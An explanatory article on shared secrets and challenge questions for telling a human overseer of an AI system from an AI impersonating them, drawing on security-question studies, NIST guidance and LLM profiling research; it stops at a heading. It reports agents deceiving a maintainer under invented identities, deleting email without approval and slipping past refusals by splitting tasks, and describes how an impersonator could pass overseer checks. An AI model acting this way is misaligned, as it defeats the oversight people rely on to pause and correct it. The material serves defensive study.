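# Shared secrets and challenge questions for telling a human overseer from an AI impersonator

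## What is a knowledge-based check, and what does it have to tell apart?

A knowledge-based check confirms who someone is by asking for something that only that person should know, such as a sentry's password or a mother's maiden name. These checks matter for controlling AI systems because people mostly supervise those systems by text or voice, and AI models can now write and speak convincingly as another person. Here, an *overseer* is a person entitled to instruct, approve, pause or correct an AI system. An *impersonator* is an AI system that presents itself as a particular overseer, regardless of who directs it.

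### A message in Mara's name

Suppose a company runs an AI agent, meaning a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser and a command line. Mara, its overseer, has paused it. A request then arrives in her name to restart the agent and give it wider permissions. The wording sounds like her and the project names are right. The *claimant* is whoever says they are the overseer, truthfully or not. The *verifier* is the person, program or AI agent that must decide whether to believe the claimant.

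An AI system needs no motives of its own to impersonate Mara, since a person can direct it to. There is also some evidence of agents deceiving people on their own initiative. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on a challenge it had run 122 times across several models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the most serious case, the agent invented online identities and used them to press the maintainer of an open-source project to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused. The agent didn't imitate a named overseer, but much as in the Mara message, it aimed to get someone's approval under a false name.

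Who receives the message makes a large difference. A colleague can notice an odd phrase, bring up last week's meeting, or ring Mara on a number already on file. An approval program can only compare what the claimant submits with what it has stored, so charm and urgency have no effect on it. The recipient might also be another AI agent that manages the company's servers and takes requests in ordinary language. Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (2026) points out that a sentence, unlike a direct request from one program to another, doesn't include the caller's identity. It adds that such agents cannot reliably separate instructions from the other text they read. An AI verifier can therefore be open to persuasion, as the colleague is, but it lacks the colleague's years of acquaintance with Mara.

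### The stages of a check

A check has four stages: enrolment, challenge, response and decision. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes this sequence in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) for government online services, and it fits the approval program well. At enrolment, Mara proves who she is by some other means, such as identity documents, and the program ties a secret or a device to her account. Months later, a claimant asks for the restart. The program issues a challenge, the claimant responds, and the program checks the response against the account. It then passes a yes or no to the system that will act on it, which NIST calls the relying party. One machine may play several of these roles.

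Every later check depends on enrolment. If an impersonator managed to register its own device under Mara's name, each check would work correctly and still admit the impersonator. The colleague never enrolled Mara and relies instead on memories from their years of working together. This is convenient, but nobody ever decided which of those memories should stay secret.

### Four kinds of evidence

The colleague might ask Mara for the name of her first school. This is a *personal-fact question*, which is about the claimant's life and has an answer whether or not anyone runs a check. Security questions on websites are of this type, and NIST withdrew them because of their poor record. NIST's *Authenticators and Verifiers* says one reason is that they often rely on information that is "private but not secret".

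A *shared-memory question* asks about something the claimant and the verifier experienced together. The best-known case involves the carmaker Ferrari. Fortune (2024), citing unnamed people, reports that an executive took a call from someone who sounded like the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days before, and the caller hung up. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO* adds that the caller was pressing for help with a confidential and urgent financial transaction. The question worked, but the executive was already suspicious of the caller's intonation when he asked it. The case is also weak evidence that such a question would stop an impersonator with access to Vigna's messages, which might well mention the book.

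Mara and her colleague could instead have agreed last spring on a phrase for this situation. A *prearranged secret* is a word, phrase or key agreed in advance to check identity. Because it has no other use, it will not appear in a biography, a school record or an old email unless somebody writes it there.

Finally, Mara might read out a *one-time code*, a secret value that the verifier accepts once and then discards. In the common version, her device and the verifier hold the same long key. Each computes a short code from that key and the current time (or a counter), and the verifier checks whether the codes match. Alternatively, the device can hold a private key that never leaves it. The verifier sends a fresh random value, the device signs it, and the verifier checks the signature with the matching public key, which need not be secret.

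Security engineers usually sort evidence differently, into something you know, such as a password; something you have, such as a device with a key in it; and something you are, such as a fingerprint. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* classes a printed list of single-use codes as something you have, although Mara could in principle memorise the codes. Reading out the right entry proves that she has the list. A PIN plus a password is still a single factor in NIST's scheme, because both are things you know. The answer to a personal-fact question does not qualify even as something you know, because NIST requires a secret and does not accept such an answer as one.

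Knowledge-based checks are particularly weak against AI. *AI Identity* (2026) observes that human authentication rests on a single body, which persists between sessions and resists cloning. Knowledge is the authentication factor least tied to that body, and an answer can be copied exactly, unlike a fingerprint. Recognising a voice is not a safe substitute, and NIST forbids voice comparison as a biometric method.

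### Errors and guesses

A check can make two kinds of error. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of impersonators that pass, so if 6 out of 200 get through, it is 3%. The *false rejection rate* is the share of genuine overseers that fail. If Mara takes the check 40 times and fails twice, hers is 5%. NIST gives an everyday example of false rejection, in which a person enrolls with "Central High" and later answers "Central High School". A program that compares the answers letter by letter would reject the second one, though a colleague would accept it.

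Making a check stricter usually lowers the rate of false acceptances and raises the rate of false rejections, so someone has to choose the balance. For biometrics such as fingerprints and faces, NIST requires that no more than one impostor in 10,000 match by accident, and recommends that genuine users fail less than 5% of the time. These limits allow false rejections at up to 500 times the rate of false acceptances, on the reasoning that a genuine user can try again or use another method. The same balance suits a request to restart an agent with wider permissions, where a delay does little harm. It would suit a request to *stop* an agent much less well, because turning away the real Mara could be more dangerous than accepting an impostor.

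*Entropy* is the usual measure of how hard a secret is for an impersonator to guess. NIST's *Glossary* defines it as the amount of uncertainty an attacker faces about the value of a secret. A secret with *N* equally likely values has log₂ *N* bits of entropy, so each additional bit doubles the number of possibilities. A random six-digit code has a million possible values, or about 19.9 bits. An impersonator has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing it on the first try, and about a one-in-10,000 chance over the 100 failed attempts that NIST allows before a verifier must disable the code device.

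By comparison, if an impersonator knows only the town where Mara grew up, and the town has eight primary schools of equal size, the name of her first school has 3 bits of entropy and a single guess succeeds one time in eight. Real answers are rarely so evenly spread. If half the town's children went to one school, guessing that school succeeds half the time. When a verifier allows only one attempt, the question's strength depends on the probability of the most likely answer, which here gives it 1 bit.

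Entropy measures what the attacker does not know, so the same question can have very different entropy against different attackers. The school question has no entropy against an impersonator that has read Mara's CV. A false acceptance rate also depends on the attacker, so it means little unless we know who the impostors were. NIST's figure of one in 10,000 applies to "zero-effort" impostors, people who present their own finger or face without trying to imitate anybody, so it does not apply to an AI model trying to write as Mara.

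### What the impersonator can see

An *outsider* has only public information, such as Mara's professional profile, her talks and her relatives' posts. An *insider* can also read her private files. An *eavesdropper* has seen earlier checks and may be able to repeat Mara's answers, which security engineers call a replay attack. An impersonator can be both an insider and an eavesdropper, for instance if it reads the chat in which the colleague once asked Mara about her school.

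| Evidence | Outsider | Insider | Eavesdropper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal fact | May look it up or infer it | Often finds it in files | Repeats the earlier answer |
| Shared memory | Usually has to guess | Finds it if anyone wrote it down | Repeats it if the same question comes up again |
| Prearranged secret | Has to guess | Finds it if Mara stored it in her files | Repeats it if Mara gave it in full |
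| One-time code or key | Has to guess | Succeeds if it can read the codes or operate the device | Gains nothing from a used code |

An AI assistant may have insider access from its first day because its job is to read the files, whereas a human fraudster must first steal that access or get hired. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts how Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave the open-source agent OpenClaw access to her real email account in February 2026 so that it could suggest what to archive or delete. The episode became known because the agent began deleting mail without her approval, though it never posed as her. A system with that access can read years of correspondence, including anything in it that a colleague might think to ask about.

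Mara's assistant may be able to act as well as read. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) notes that agents often operate a user's browser in a way that outside services can't tell apart from the user. If Mara's assistant works like this, its activity looks to a service like Mara's own session. A confirmation code sent to her inbox would then reach the assistant too. NIST already rules out email as a separate channel for authentication, for older reasons such as interception in transit and accounts protected only by a password.

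Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wants companies to treat AI models as insider risks. That seems the right starting assumption for identity checks when an assistant can read the overseer's mail. It would be too pessimistic for a stranger's model with no such access, which starts as an outsider.

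### Is it human, is it Mara, does she want this?

People who doubt a message like the one in Mara's name often ask whether they are "talking to an AI". Whether they are talking to Mara is a separate question, and so is whether Mara wants the agent restarted with wider permissions.

Proof that a human is behind a message need not reveal which human. *Personhood credentials* (2024) analyses a digital credential that lets people show online services that they are real people and not AIs, without disclosing any personal information. A valid credential would show Mara's colleague that a person is behind the request, but that person could be a thief. If Mara told her AI assistant to send the message, the sender is an AI but the instruction is genuine. For such cases, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends explicit delegation, in which the access token (the digital pass that a service checks)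 names both the user who gave the authority and the agent using it.

Knowing a secret bears directly only on whether the claimant is Mara. A check shows that the claimant can produce the secret, which shows that the claimant is Mara only if nobody else can produce it. Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues (2025) state in the authentication volume of NIST's guidelines that its protections are not meant to cover a user who willingly discloses a secret, and that few technical controls can detect this. An impersonator can also pass the check without the secret leaking beforehand. In a *relay*, it forwards the verifier's question to the real Mara under some pretext and returns her correct answer as its own, without her knowing what she is helping to approve.

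The check must also establish whether Mara approved the action itself. NIST distinguishes authentication, which concerns who the claimant is, from authorisation, the decision to grant access. It also defines "authentication intent", a confirmation that the user meant to authenticate, for example by pressing a button. This makes it harder for malicious software to use Mara's key without her knowledge, but pressing the button shows only that she meant to log in. She may have wanted the restart and never heard of the wider permissions. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, argue that besides establishing who an agent is or whether someone has delegated a credential to it, a system must decide whether the specific request, in its context, satisfies the applicable policy. They propose a cryptographic proof that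 binds these elements together. Their subject is the authority of agents rather than the identity of overseers, but there is the same gap between confirming an identity and confirming approval of a specific request. A colleague can narrow it by ringing Mara on the number already on file, reading her the whole request, including the permissions, and asking whether that is what she wants.

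## How well did security questions work before language models?

For years, websites asked questions about personal facts, such as "What was the name of your first school?", to let people who had lost a password back into their accounts. Users' stored answers and a few experiments give a good idea of how often these questions admitted impostors who had no help from AI, and how often they locked out the real account holder.

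### Popular answers

The largest source is Google's records, which Bonneau, Caron and colleagues (2015) used in *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* to measure both kinds of error. They estimated how easily a stranger could guess an answer by analysing hundreds of millions of stored answers, with more than 100,000 in each group. For how well owners remembered their own answers, they used about 11 million account recovery claims from 2013.

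The researchers calculated the guessing figures without breaking into any accounts. They worked out what share of users' answers an attacker would guess by trying answers in order, starting with the most common. For favourite food, "pizza" alone would match 19.7% of English-speaking users, according to Bursztein and Caron (2015), in *New Research*, a summary on Google's security blog. For these users, the question therefore has about 2.3 bits of security against a single guess. With ten guesses, an attacker would get 43% of Korean speakers' favourite foods and 39% of their cities of birth, nearly 24% of Arabic speakers' first teachers, and 21% of Spanish speakers' fathers' middle names.

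An attacker has to know which answers are popular, but can find out cheaply. Lists of common names are public. For the food question, the researchers asked 1,000 people through a crowdsourcing service. *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* (2016), a blog summary with the same title as the paper, says this took less than a day and cost $100.

Earlier work had made such questions look somewhat safer. The Register's *Password reset questions dead easy to guess* (2010) describes a study, also led by Bonneau, that used 270 million pairs of first and last names from Facebook. The study estimated a one-in-80 chance of guessing a common answer, such as a mother's maiden name, within three attempts. Bonneau and colleagues later used Google's data to compare real answers with the distribution of surnames in the population, and found that the real answers were easier to guess.

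One cause was that many users had given false answers. A single well-chosen guess would have matched 4.2% of English-speaking users' answers when asked for their frequent flyer number, even though everyone's number should be different. That is about 4.6 bits of entropy, compared with about 30 for a random nine-digit number. The guess would have worked so often because many people had made up the same answer. In a survey, 37% of those who admitted to giving fake answers said they did it to make them harder to guess, but overall the fake answers made guessing easier. (Google's blog post gives this as 37% of all people, but the paper's abstract has the narrower wording.)

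### Answers that other people know

The Google figures are for a stranger guessing blindly. Someone impersonating a particular person can use what they already know about that person or find out more.

*It's no secret* (Schechter, Brush and Egelman, 2009) measured how often participants' acquaintances could guess their answers to the questions that AOL, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo then used for resetting webmail passwords. Acquaintances whom the participants would not have trusted with their passwords guessed 17% of the answers correctly. CIO's *Study*, a press report on the research, gives a figure of 28% for trusted partners answering Hotmail's questions.

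The researchers also tried guessing without any personal knowledge. They guessed 13% of the answers within five attempts by trying the most popular answers from other participants. This figure is weaker evidence than the 17%, because the participants came from much the same area, and neighbours tend to give similar answers about towns and sports teams. The study was also small, with 130 people according to *Are Your “Secret Questions” Too Easily Answered?*. Still, Reeder and Schechter (2011), looking back at this research, write that none of the questions was secure and reliable enough to identify a user on its own.

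The best-known victim was Sarah Palin, the Republican candidate for US vice-president in 2008. An intruder got into her Yahoo email account by answering "Where did you meet your spouse?" with "Wasilla High School". CIO reports that David Kernell, the student accused of the break-in, said he found the answers in less than an hour of online research. Journalists had been writing about Palin's life for weeks, so most overseers of AI systems would have been harder to research in 2008.

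Public records can give away an ordinary person's answers too. *Messin' with Texas* (Griffith and Jakobsson, 2005) studied the mother's maiden name, then a common security check at North American banks. Texas marriage records list the bride's maiden name, so the researchers tested how often they could match a person to the right parents' marriage.

Without those records, a mother's maiden name is fairly hard to guess. Maiden names in the Texas marriages from 1966 to 2002 had about 12.9 bits of entropy, and only about 0.9% of people in the US have the most common surname, Smith. Griffith and Jakobsson assumed that a person's parents had married in the county where the person was born, no more than about five years before the birth. This left only one possible maiden name for nearly 2.4 million people, or 29.8% of the birth records they used. For 47.5%, it left at most one bit of uncertainty,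 the same as a coin toss. Using all their methods, they deduced maiden names for about 4.1 million Texans.

Some of those deductions may be wrong. If the parents married in another county, or ten years before the birth, the one remaining name could belong to a different couple. Searching a longer span of years is more likely to include the right marriage, but it leaves fewer people with only one candidate. The researchers often needed only the right maiden name, though, not the right couple. In one of their examples, 40 marriages fit a person and 30 of the brides were called Martinez, so the first guess would be right three times in four.

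Taking the records offline did little to help. Texas removed its birth indexes from the web in October 2000, but Griffith and Jakobsson found copies on the Internet Archive and on a genealogy site. They concluded that facts about the world are not true secrets.

Favourite foods and maiden names therefore fail for different reasons. No public register lists people's favourite foods, but so many people share the same ones that a stranger can often guess the answer. Maiden names are harder to guess, but they appear in public records. A fix for the first problem may not help with the second. For example, Reeder and Schechter suggest that a website could make users pick another question if more than one in 500 people had given the same answer. This would limit a stranger's first guess to about a 0.2% chance of success, but it would not hinder anyone who had read the marriage register.

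### Why obscure questions failed too

More obscure questions are harder for an impostor to guess, but the user is also more likely to forget the answers, because a fact usually stays obscure by seldom coming up. People remember where they were born partly because they often have to enter it on forms. Hardly anyone needs to know a library card number by heart, and only 22% of the Google users who had given one as their answer could recall it.

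Account recovery makes this worse because people answer the question once, when they set up the account, and may not see it again for years. Reeder and Schechter point out that they therefore get no practice. Tastes also change. PLANADVISER's *Secret Questions Can Be Easy to Break* reports that in the Google data, recall of the favourite-food answer fell from 74% after a month to 53% after three months and 47% after a year. In the webmail experiment, participants forgot 20% of their own answers within six months.

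The table compares guessing with recall for some of Google's questions. The figures come from Bursztein and Caron, except those for guessing the frequent flyer number, which come from the 2016 summary.

| Question | Stranger guesses it | Owner recalls it |
|---|---|---|
| City of birth | 6.9% in ten guesses | 79% |
| Father's middle name | 14.6% in ten guesses | 74% |
| Both together | 1% in ten guesses | 59% |
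| Frequent flyer number | 4.2% in one guess | 9% |

The frequent flyer number worked very poorly as a security question, since the owner was only about twice as likely to get it right as a stranger who guessed the most popular answer once. Across all questions, 40% of English-speaking users in the US could not give their answer when they needed it. When Google sent users a code instead, more than 80% succeeded by text message and nearly 75% by email.

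Researchers calculated from Google's data that asking two questions would make a stranger's task much harder but would turn away about four in ten owners. Google never did this. The combined figures are almost exactly the products of the separate ones, as we would expect if getting one answer right made getting the other right no more likely. Assuming such independence may be reasonable for blind guessing, but it is far too optimistic if the attacker has found a family tree, which could well contain both answers.

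Letting people write their own questions didn't solve the problem either. CIO reports that a stranger could answer 15% of such questions within five attempts. Part of the reason is that a good question needs an answer that is memorable, unusual, absent from the internet and unknown to acquaintances, and few people think of all these conditions when filling in a form. Reeder and Schechter note that one participant's question was "What color are my eyes?"

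An impostor can look up an answer that the owner has to remember for years. If owners recall their father's middle name 74% of the time and a well-informed impostor gets it right almost every time, a correct answer doesn't prove identity and is slightly better evidence of the impostor than of the owner.

### The "Get Transcript" breach

In 2015, thieves exploited this weakness on a large scale through Get Transcript, a US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) online service that let taxpayers download records of their past returns. To get in, a person gave details such as a Social Security number and date of birth, then answered questions based on financial records, for instance about a former address or a loan. Users could not choose common, easily guessed answers because the answers came from these records, but this also meant that other organisations already had the answers on file.

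The thieves already had personal data from elsewhere. In May 2015 the IRS announced that they had got into about 100,000 accounts, roughly half of those they had tried. By February 2016, after further investigation, it had raised its count of accounts they might have accessed to more than 700,000. Because the thieves started with their targets' details, the success rate of one half is a better guide to how an impostor who has done some research would fare than to how a stranger with only a name would.

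In 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, advised agencies to stop using security questions to verify people online. Of the six agencies it examined, two, including the IRS, had already stopped using them, and four still used them for some services. Officials objected, with reason, that the alternatives were expensive and didn't suit everybody, since some applicants have no mobile phone. A check that asks only for facts about someone's life needs no equipment, which helps explain why it remained in use so long after research had shown it to be weak.

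### What NIST's guidelines now say

The authentication volume of NIST's July 2025 guidelines, which covers people returning to an account, forbids services to prompt users for "knowledge-based authentication", such as the name of a first pet, or security questions when they choose passwords. Read literally, this rule applies only when users choose a password, but NIST also does not count a personal fact as a secret, which rules out these questions at login too.

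The volume on enrolment states more bluntly that knowledge-based verification or authentication "SHALL NOT be used for identity verification", the step that links applicants to the identity documents they present. NIST (2022) explained that the previous edition let services use the method with "Fair" evidence, a weaker class of identity document, though it could not meet the verification requirements at the two higher levels of assurance. The new edition still allows what NIST calls "credential service providers", the organisations that enrol users and manage their accounts, to use such questions in fraud management. A strange answer might prompt a closer look, but it would be weak evidence of fraud because real users often forget their answers.

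NIST's reasoning matches the two failures in the studies. Help Net Security's *Why are we still asking KBA questions to authenticate identity?* quotes NIST's explanation that attackers can easily discover many of the answers and that many questions have relatively few possible answers. NIST concluded that these weaknesses together create "an unacceptably high risk of successful use by an attacker".

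NIST wrote these rules for government information systems that employees, contractors and private individuals use over networks, although other organisations can adopt them. A government website puts similar questions to huge numbers of strangers, whereas Mara's colleague has one claimant, can invent a question on the spot, and can ask another if the reply sounds odd. None of these studies tested a conversation like that, so their percentages don't directly apply to it.

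The colleague can easily avoid questions with popular answers. Questions whose answers are recorded somewhere are harder to avoid, because the colleague would have to know what Mara has written down or posted over the years and what other people have written about her.

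## How much can a model infer or look up about a person?

Until recently, an impostor had to read everything Mara had written and posted over the years to learn what was in it, and few people were worth that effort. A language model can read it all in minutes. An outsider with a model can therefore answer a colleague's question by deducing the answer from hints in ordinary text or by finding it on the web. Neither method requires access to her private files or anything the model stored during training.

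### Hints in ordinary posts

Suppose Mara once wrote this on a forum, under a username:

> Sat my Leaving Cert a few weeks after the ash cloud and swore I'd never study again. Now I review pull requests on the U-Bahn every morning and miss swimming in the Lee.

She doesn't state her age, job or where she grew up, but there are clues to all three. Pupils usually sit the Leaving Cert, the Irish school-leaving exam, in June at 17 to 19. Volcanic ash closed much of Europe's airspace in April 2010, so she is now in her mid-thirties. Pull requests are proposed changes to code, so she probably works in software. There is a River Lee in Cork and another in London (more often spelled Lea), but Cork is more likely given the Irish exam. The word "U-Bahn" narrows her current home to a handful of cities, mostly in Germany and Austria, and a later post about a local football match might reveal which one.

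This is called *attribute inference*, which means deducing an unstated fact about a person from what they have written or done. A patient human could make each of these deductions with some searching. A model needs less searching because it already has the background knowledge, and it can process thousands of posts at little cost.

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad measurement of how well language models infer personal attributes from text. Nine models read the comments of 520 Reddit users and made up to three ranked guesses at each of eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was right for 85.5% of the labels, and one of its three guesses was right for 95.2%. It took 5 to 20 seconds per profile, while the researchers took about 13 minutes, or roughly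 112 hours to label all 520.

The second figure matters because many checks allow more than one try. If a login page accepts three attempts, an impersonator can submit all three guesses, which cuts its failure rate from 14.5% to 4.8%. The gain is partly an artefact, because more than a quarter of the labels concerned sex, where two guesses will normally cover both answers. Without those labels, GPT-4's first-guess accuracy works out at about 81%.

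The researchers labelled the 520 users' profiles by reading them, with help from search engines and the names of the forums, neither of which the models had. They did not check the labels with the users. A second person labelled about a quarter of the data and agreed with the original labels in 222 of 246 cases. GPT-4's score of 85.5% therefore measures agreement with careful readers, and some of its apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels. On the 222 agreed labels, its first guess was right 92.7% of the time.

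A bigger limitation is that many attributes had no label. Eight attributes for 520 people make 4,160 possible facts, and the main results cover the 1,066 that the labellers could infer with reasonable certainty. City of birth is a real security question, but only 41 users had a usable label for place of birth. GPT-4 matched 38 of them, which is 92.7% of the 41 but about 7% of the 520. It may have guessed others correctly, but there were no labels to check them against. The researchers also chose the forums because people were likely to reveal personal details there. An impersonator who needs one particular fact about Mara can't assume that she has left hints about it.

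### Newer tests and synthetic people

More recent scores are similar. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a user's posts into a network of linked people, places and topics, then queries it for one attribute at a time. The system succeeded on 86.7% of the labels in SynthPAI, a collection of invented people, and 84.6% in PANDORA, a collection of real Reddit histories. Plain prompting, as used by Staab and colleagues, scored higher on both, at 88.7% and 92.1%, although it failed on seven PANDORA users whose histories were too long for the model. The network is mainly meant to show which posts revealed an attribute, so a somewhat lower score is acceptable. These results don't show how much models have improved since 2023, because the tests differ and every method ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

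PANDORA avoids one weakness of the earlier study because its labels come from tags that users attached to their own names. The researchers also removed comments that stated a user's age or sex outright. However, they tested only age and sex on real people, and the result for all eight attributes comes from SynthPAI.

*A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024) presents SynthPAI, a dataset of synthetic comments for studying how models infer personal attributes. It was created because publishing real people's data raises legal and ethical problems. GPT-4 generated 300 fictional people, and AI agents playing them wrote 7,823 comments in 103 discussion threads. Human judges could barely tell these comments from real ones, and tests of 18 models on SynthPAI led to the same conclusions as tests on real Reddit data.

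That makes it a fair substitute for studying the eight attributes, but it doesn't test most of what an identity check might ask about. The invented people have only those attributes and a writing style, with no pets, old classmates or relatives who post photographs of them. The agents also had instructions to write comments that strongly reflected their profiles without stating the attributes, so the hints may be more plentiful than in real posts. And because a model wrote the hints, another model may find them easier to decode than hints written by a person, for instance if both models share the same stereotypes about nurses or people from Texas.

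On this evidence, Mara could only partly protect herself by cleaning up her old posts. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments in their dataset through a commercial anonymisation tool that blanked out the places, dates, names and organisations it detected. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%, which is still high for text with the place names removed. Khan and colleagues took 30 PANDORA users whose attributes their system had inferred correctly and deleted the posts it had cited as evidence, typically about 3% of a user's history. The system still got 73.3% right, compared with 88.3% after deleting the same number of posts at random. People repeat themselves over a long history, so other posts often contain the same hints.

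### From a username to a name

In these studies the researchers supplied the text, but a model with web access can fetch it itself. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) reports that such models can retrieve and analyse content from social media accounts, which makes it easy to profile many people.

A username gives less protection than it used to. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could name the people behind accounts on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. They chose 338 users who had linked their LinkedIn profiles, so that they could verify who owned each account. A model summarised each user's comments, removing names, handles and personal links, and the agent then searched the web for the person described.

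It identified 226 of the 338 correctly, or 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times and mostly declined to answer in the other cases, so 90% of the names it gave were right (its *precision*). Each profile cost $1 to $4 to run, which works out to $1.50 to $6 per correct identification.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these users are much easier to identify than most people who post under a username. Someone who links a LinkedIn page isn't trying to hide, and has probably been less careful in other posts. The agent identified between 25% and 52% of the users in two smaller sets from Reddit. The researchers argue that selecting such users inflates the share of people found but shouldn't affect the rate of wrong names, because a well-calibrated agent would decline to name anyone in the harder cases. That seems plausible, but they couldn't test it on accounts whose owners were unknown.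 Their closest test used partly redacted interviews with scientists, and the agent appeared to identify 9 of the 33 it tried.

An impersonator of Mara starts from her name and has to find accounts she has never linked to it. The same researchers studied this kind of matching with a different method, which compares two large sets of profiles. When it linked Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles, it found 45.1% of the true matches at 99% precision, while an adaptation of an older technique found 0.1%. The test was easier than a real search because every account had a match in the pool. Even so, Mara's forum post about the River Lee can no longer be treated as separate from her professional profile just because she wrote it under another name.

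### From a name to a dossier

In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much an agent can find about a person when it starts with only a name and an employer. The subjects were 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. The researchers compared ordinary chatbots with IcebergExplorer, an agent they had built to search repeatedly, read pages and images, and use each new fact to choose the next search. People then checked every fact. Since the paper tests several models, the clearest comparison uses only GPT-4o.

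| Method | Facts per person | Share correct | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no web search | 3.7 | 0% | 4 seconds |
| GPT-4o with search | 7.6 | 71% | 13 seconds |
| GPT-4o with search and reasoning | 9.2 | 92% | 4.6 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer using GPT-4o | 70.3 | 92% | 5.3 minutes |
| Human searchers | 15.4 | 100% | 18.2 minutes |

Without search, four of the five chatbots got no facts right about these people, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 7% right. Even with search, DeepSeek V3 was right less than 3% of the time. IcebergExplorer did best with Gemini 2.5 Pro, finding about 96 facts per person with 93% accuracy at a cost of under $3.

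The paper's summary reports over 90% accuracy within ten minutes. That is true of the GPT-4o version, but the Gemini version took about 21 minutes, slightly longer than the humans. The "human experts" were three computer science PhD students, not professional investigators. They found far fewer facts than the agent but made no mistakes, which matters because an impersonator that answers with a wrong fact fails a check that allows only one attempt.

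Academics have unusually full public records, so Chen and colleagues repeated the exercise with 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations. The agent, using GPT-4.1, found about 68 facts per person in six minutes. The volunteers judged 92% of them correct, which is better evidence than the first experiment provided because they were checking facts about their own lives. Three-quarters of the volunteers discovered information that somebody had published without their consent.

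In the experiment with academics, accuracy varied by topic. It averaged 97% for accomplishments such as publications and awards, 94% for relationships, 90% for employers and schools attended, 87% for locations, and 84% for hobbies and lifestyle. For personality and values it averaged only 52% and varied greatly between models. The agent found few facts about health or finances, and with three of the four models it found nothing about anyone's health.

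These percentages measure how often the facts the agent found were correct, not how often it could answer a question someone else had chosen. The 94% for relationships, for example, doesn't mean the agent could name the sisters of 94% of people. That category includes professional contacts as well as family and friends, and an academic's co-authors are listed on every paper. Even if an agent finds seventy or a hundred facts about someone, Mara's colleague needs only one question that those facts don't answer.

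Model refusals are an unreliable safeguard. Google's Deep Research product, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, declined every request to profile someone, but the same model inside IcebergExplorer declined only about 3% of the time. Chen and colleagues also added a standing instruction not to profile private individuals. It blocked almost nothing, because the agent splits the job into small steps that look harmless separately, such as scoring a search result. Planting misleading text on the target's web page did no better.

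### Which challenge questions are exposed?

The inference studies measure facts such as income bracket and approximate age, which few verifiers would ask Mara for. Their scoring is also lenient. Staab and colleagues count an age as correct if it is within five years. Khan and colleagues accept the right country when the label is a city, so "Ireland" would count as correct in their test of place of birth, but a website that asks for the city would reject it.

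Knowing a rough attribute can still make a precise question easier to answer. Suppose Mara's home town has eight equally popular primary schools, as in the earlier example, and a model names the town correctly 90% of the time. One guess at her first school succeeds with probability 0.9 × 1/8, or about 11%, and three different guesses raise that to about 34%. An impersonator that didn't know the town would have thousands of schools to choose from.

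The security of most questions, though, depends on whether the answer has left a public trace. The table sorts some typical questions accordingly, assuming an outsider who can search the web.

| Question | Likely public trace | Outsider's best approach |
|---|---|---|
| Job history, projects, colleagues' names | Professional profiles, staff pages, publications | Look it up |
| Mother's maiden name, city of birth, first school | Registers, family trees, alumni pages | Look it up, or narrow it to a few candidates |
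| Pet's name, favourite team, where she met her spouse | Posts by her, her friends or her relatives, if any | Search, then guess |
| Favourite food | Often none | Guess a popular answer that suits her age and background |
| Last week's lunch, a joke on a train, a book recommended in conversation | Usually none | Guess from known habits |
| A random phrase or code agreed in advance | None unless somebody publishes it | Guess at random |

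The first two rows are already lost against a capable agent, at least for anyone with an ordinary professional presence online. The pet's name is the hardest to place. It may appear in a hundred captions or nowhere at all, and the colleague who asks for it probably doesn't know which. A question about last week's lunch is safer, mainly because few people would bother to write the answer down in public. (A calendar or a card statement may record it privately, which only helps an insider.)

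But some people do write it down. One volunteer in the study by Chen and colleagues regularly posted reviews of expensive restaurants, along with location tags from cafés near work and from a second city at weekends. From these the agent deduced the volunteer's weekly commute, family home's location and rough level of wealth, none of which appeared in any single source. An impersonator with that profile would have a fair chance of answering "Where were you on Saturday?" without any record of that Saturday. A colleague would do better to ask about something that broke the routine.

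An answer also isn't secret just because it has no public trace. Financial facts were among the rarest in the agent's dossiers, yet questions based on financial records didn't stop the Get Transcript thieves. These studies didn't measure breached data of this kind.

### Facts and arbitrary secrets

The code in the last row of the table differs from the other entries because a machine picked it at random. Even a model that knows everything public about Mara has no better odds of guessing it than anyone else, unless the code has leaked.

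Secrets that people invent for themselves fall somewhere in between. In *When Intelligence Fails*, Rehman, Shah and colleagues (2025) gave models 20,000 invented user profiles, with names, birth dates, hobbies and email addresses, and asked for ten likely passwords for each. The best model included the right password only 1.34% of the time. The study tested only TinyLlama and Falcon-RW-1B, which have about a billion parameters each (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), and Flan-T5-Small, which is smaller. All three were far behind the leading models even in 2025, so the result is almost no evidence of how well a current model would do.

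The older methods that the researchers ran for comparison gave a more useful result. Simple rules, such as joining a name to a year, found the password within ten guesses for 22% of the profiles according to one of the paper's tables, and for 33% according to its text. The rules could reach either rate only if many of the passwords contained personal details. Both the passwords and the profiles were artificial, so these rates may not apply to real people. If a password joins a dog's name and a birth year, an impersonator that can look up both already has most of it. A phrase that Mara and her colleague had agreed on would have the same weakness if they had based it on her home town.

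### Has anyone tested models on security questions?

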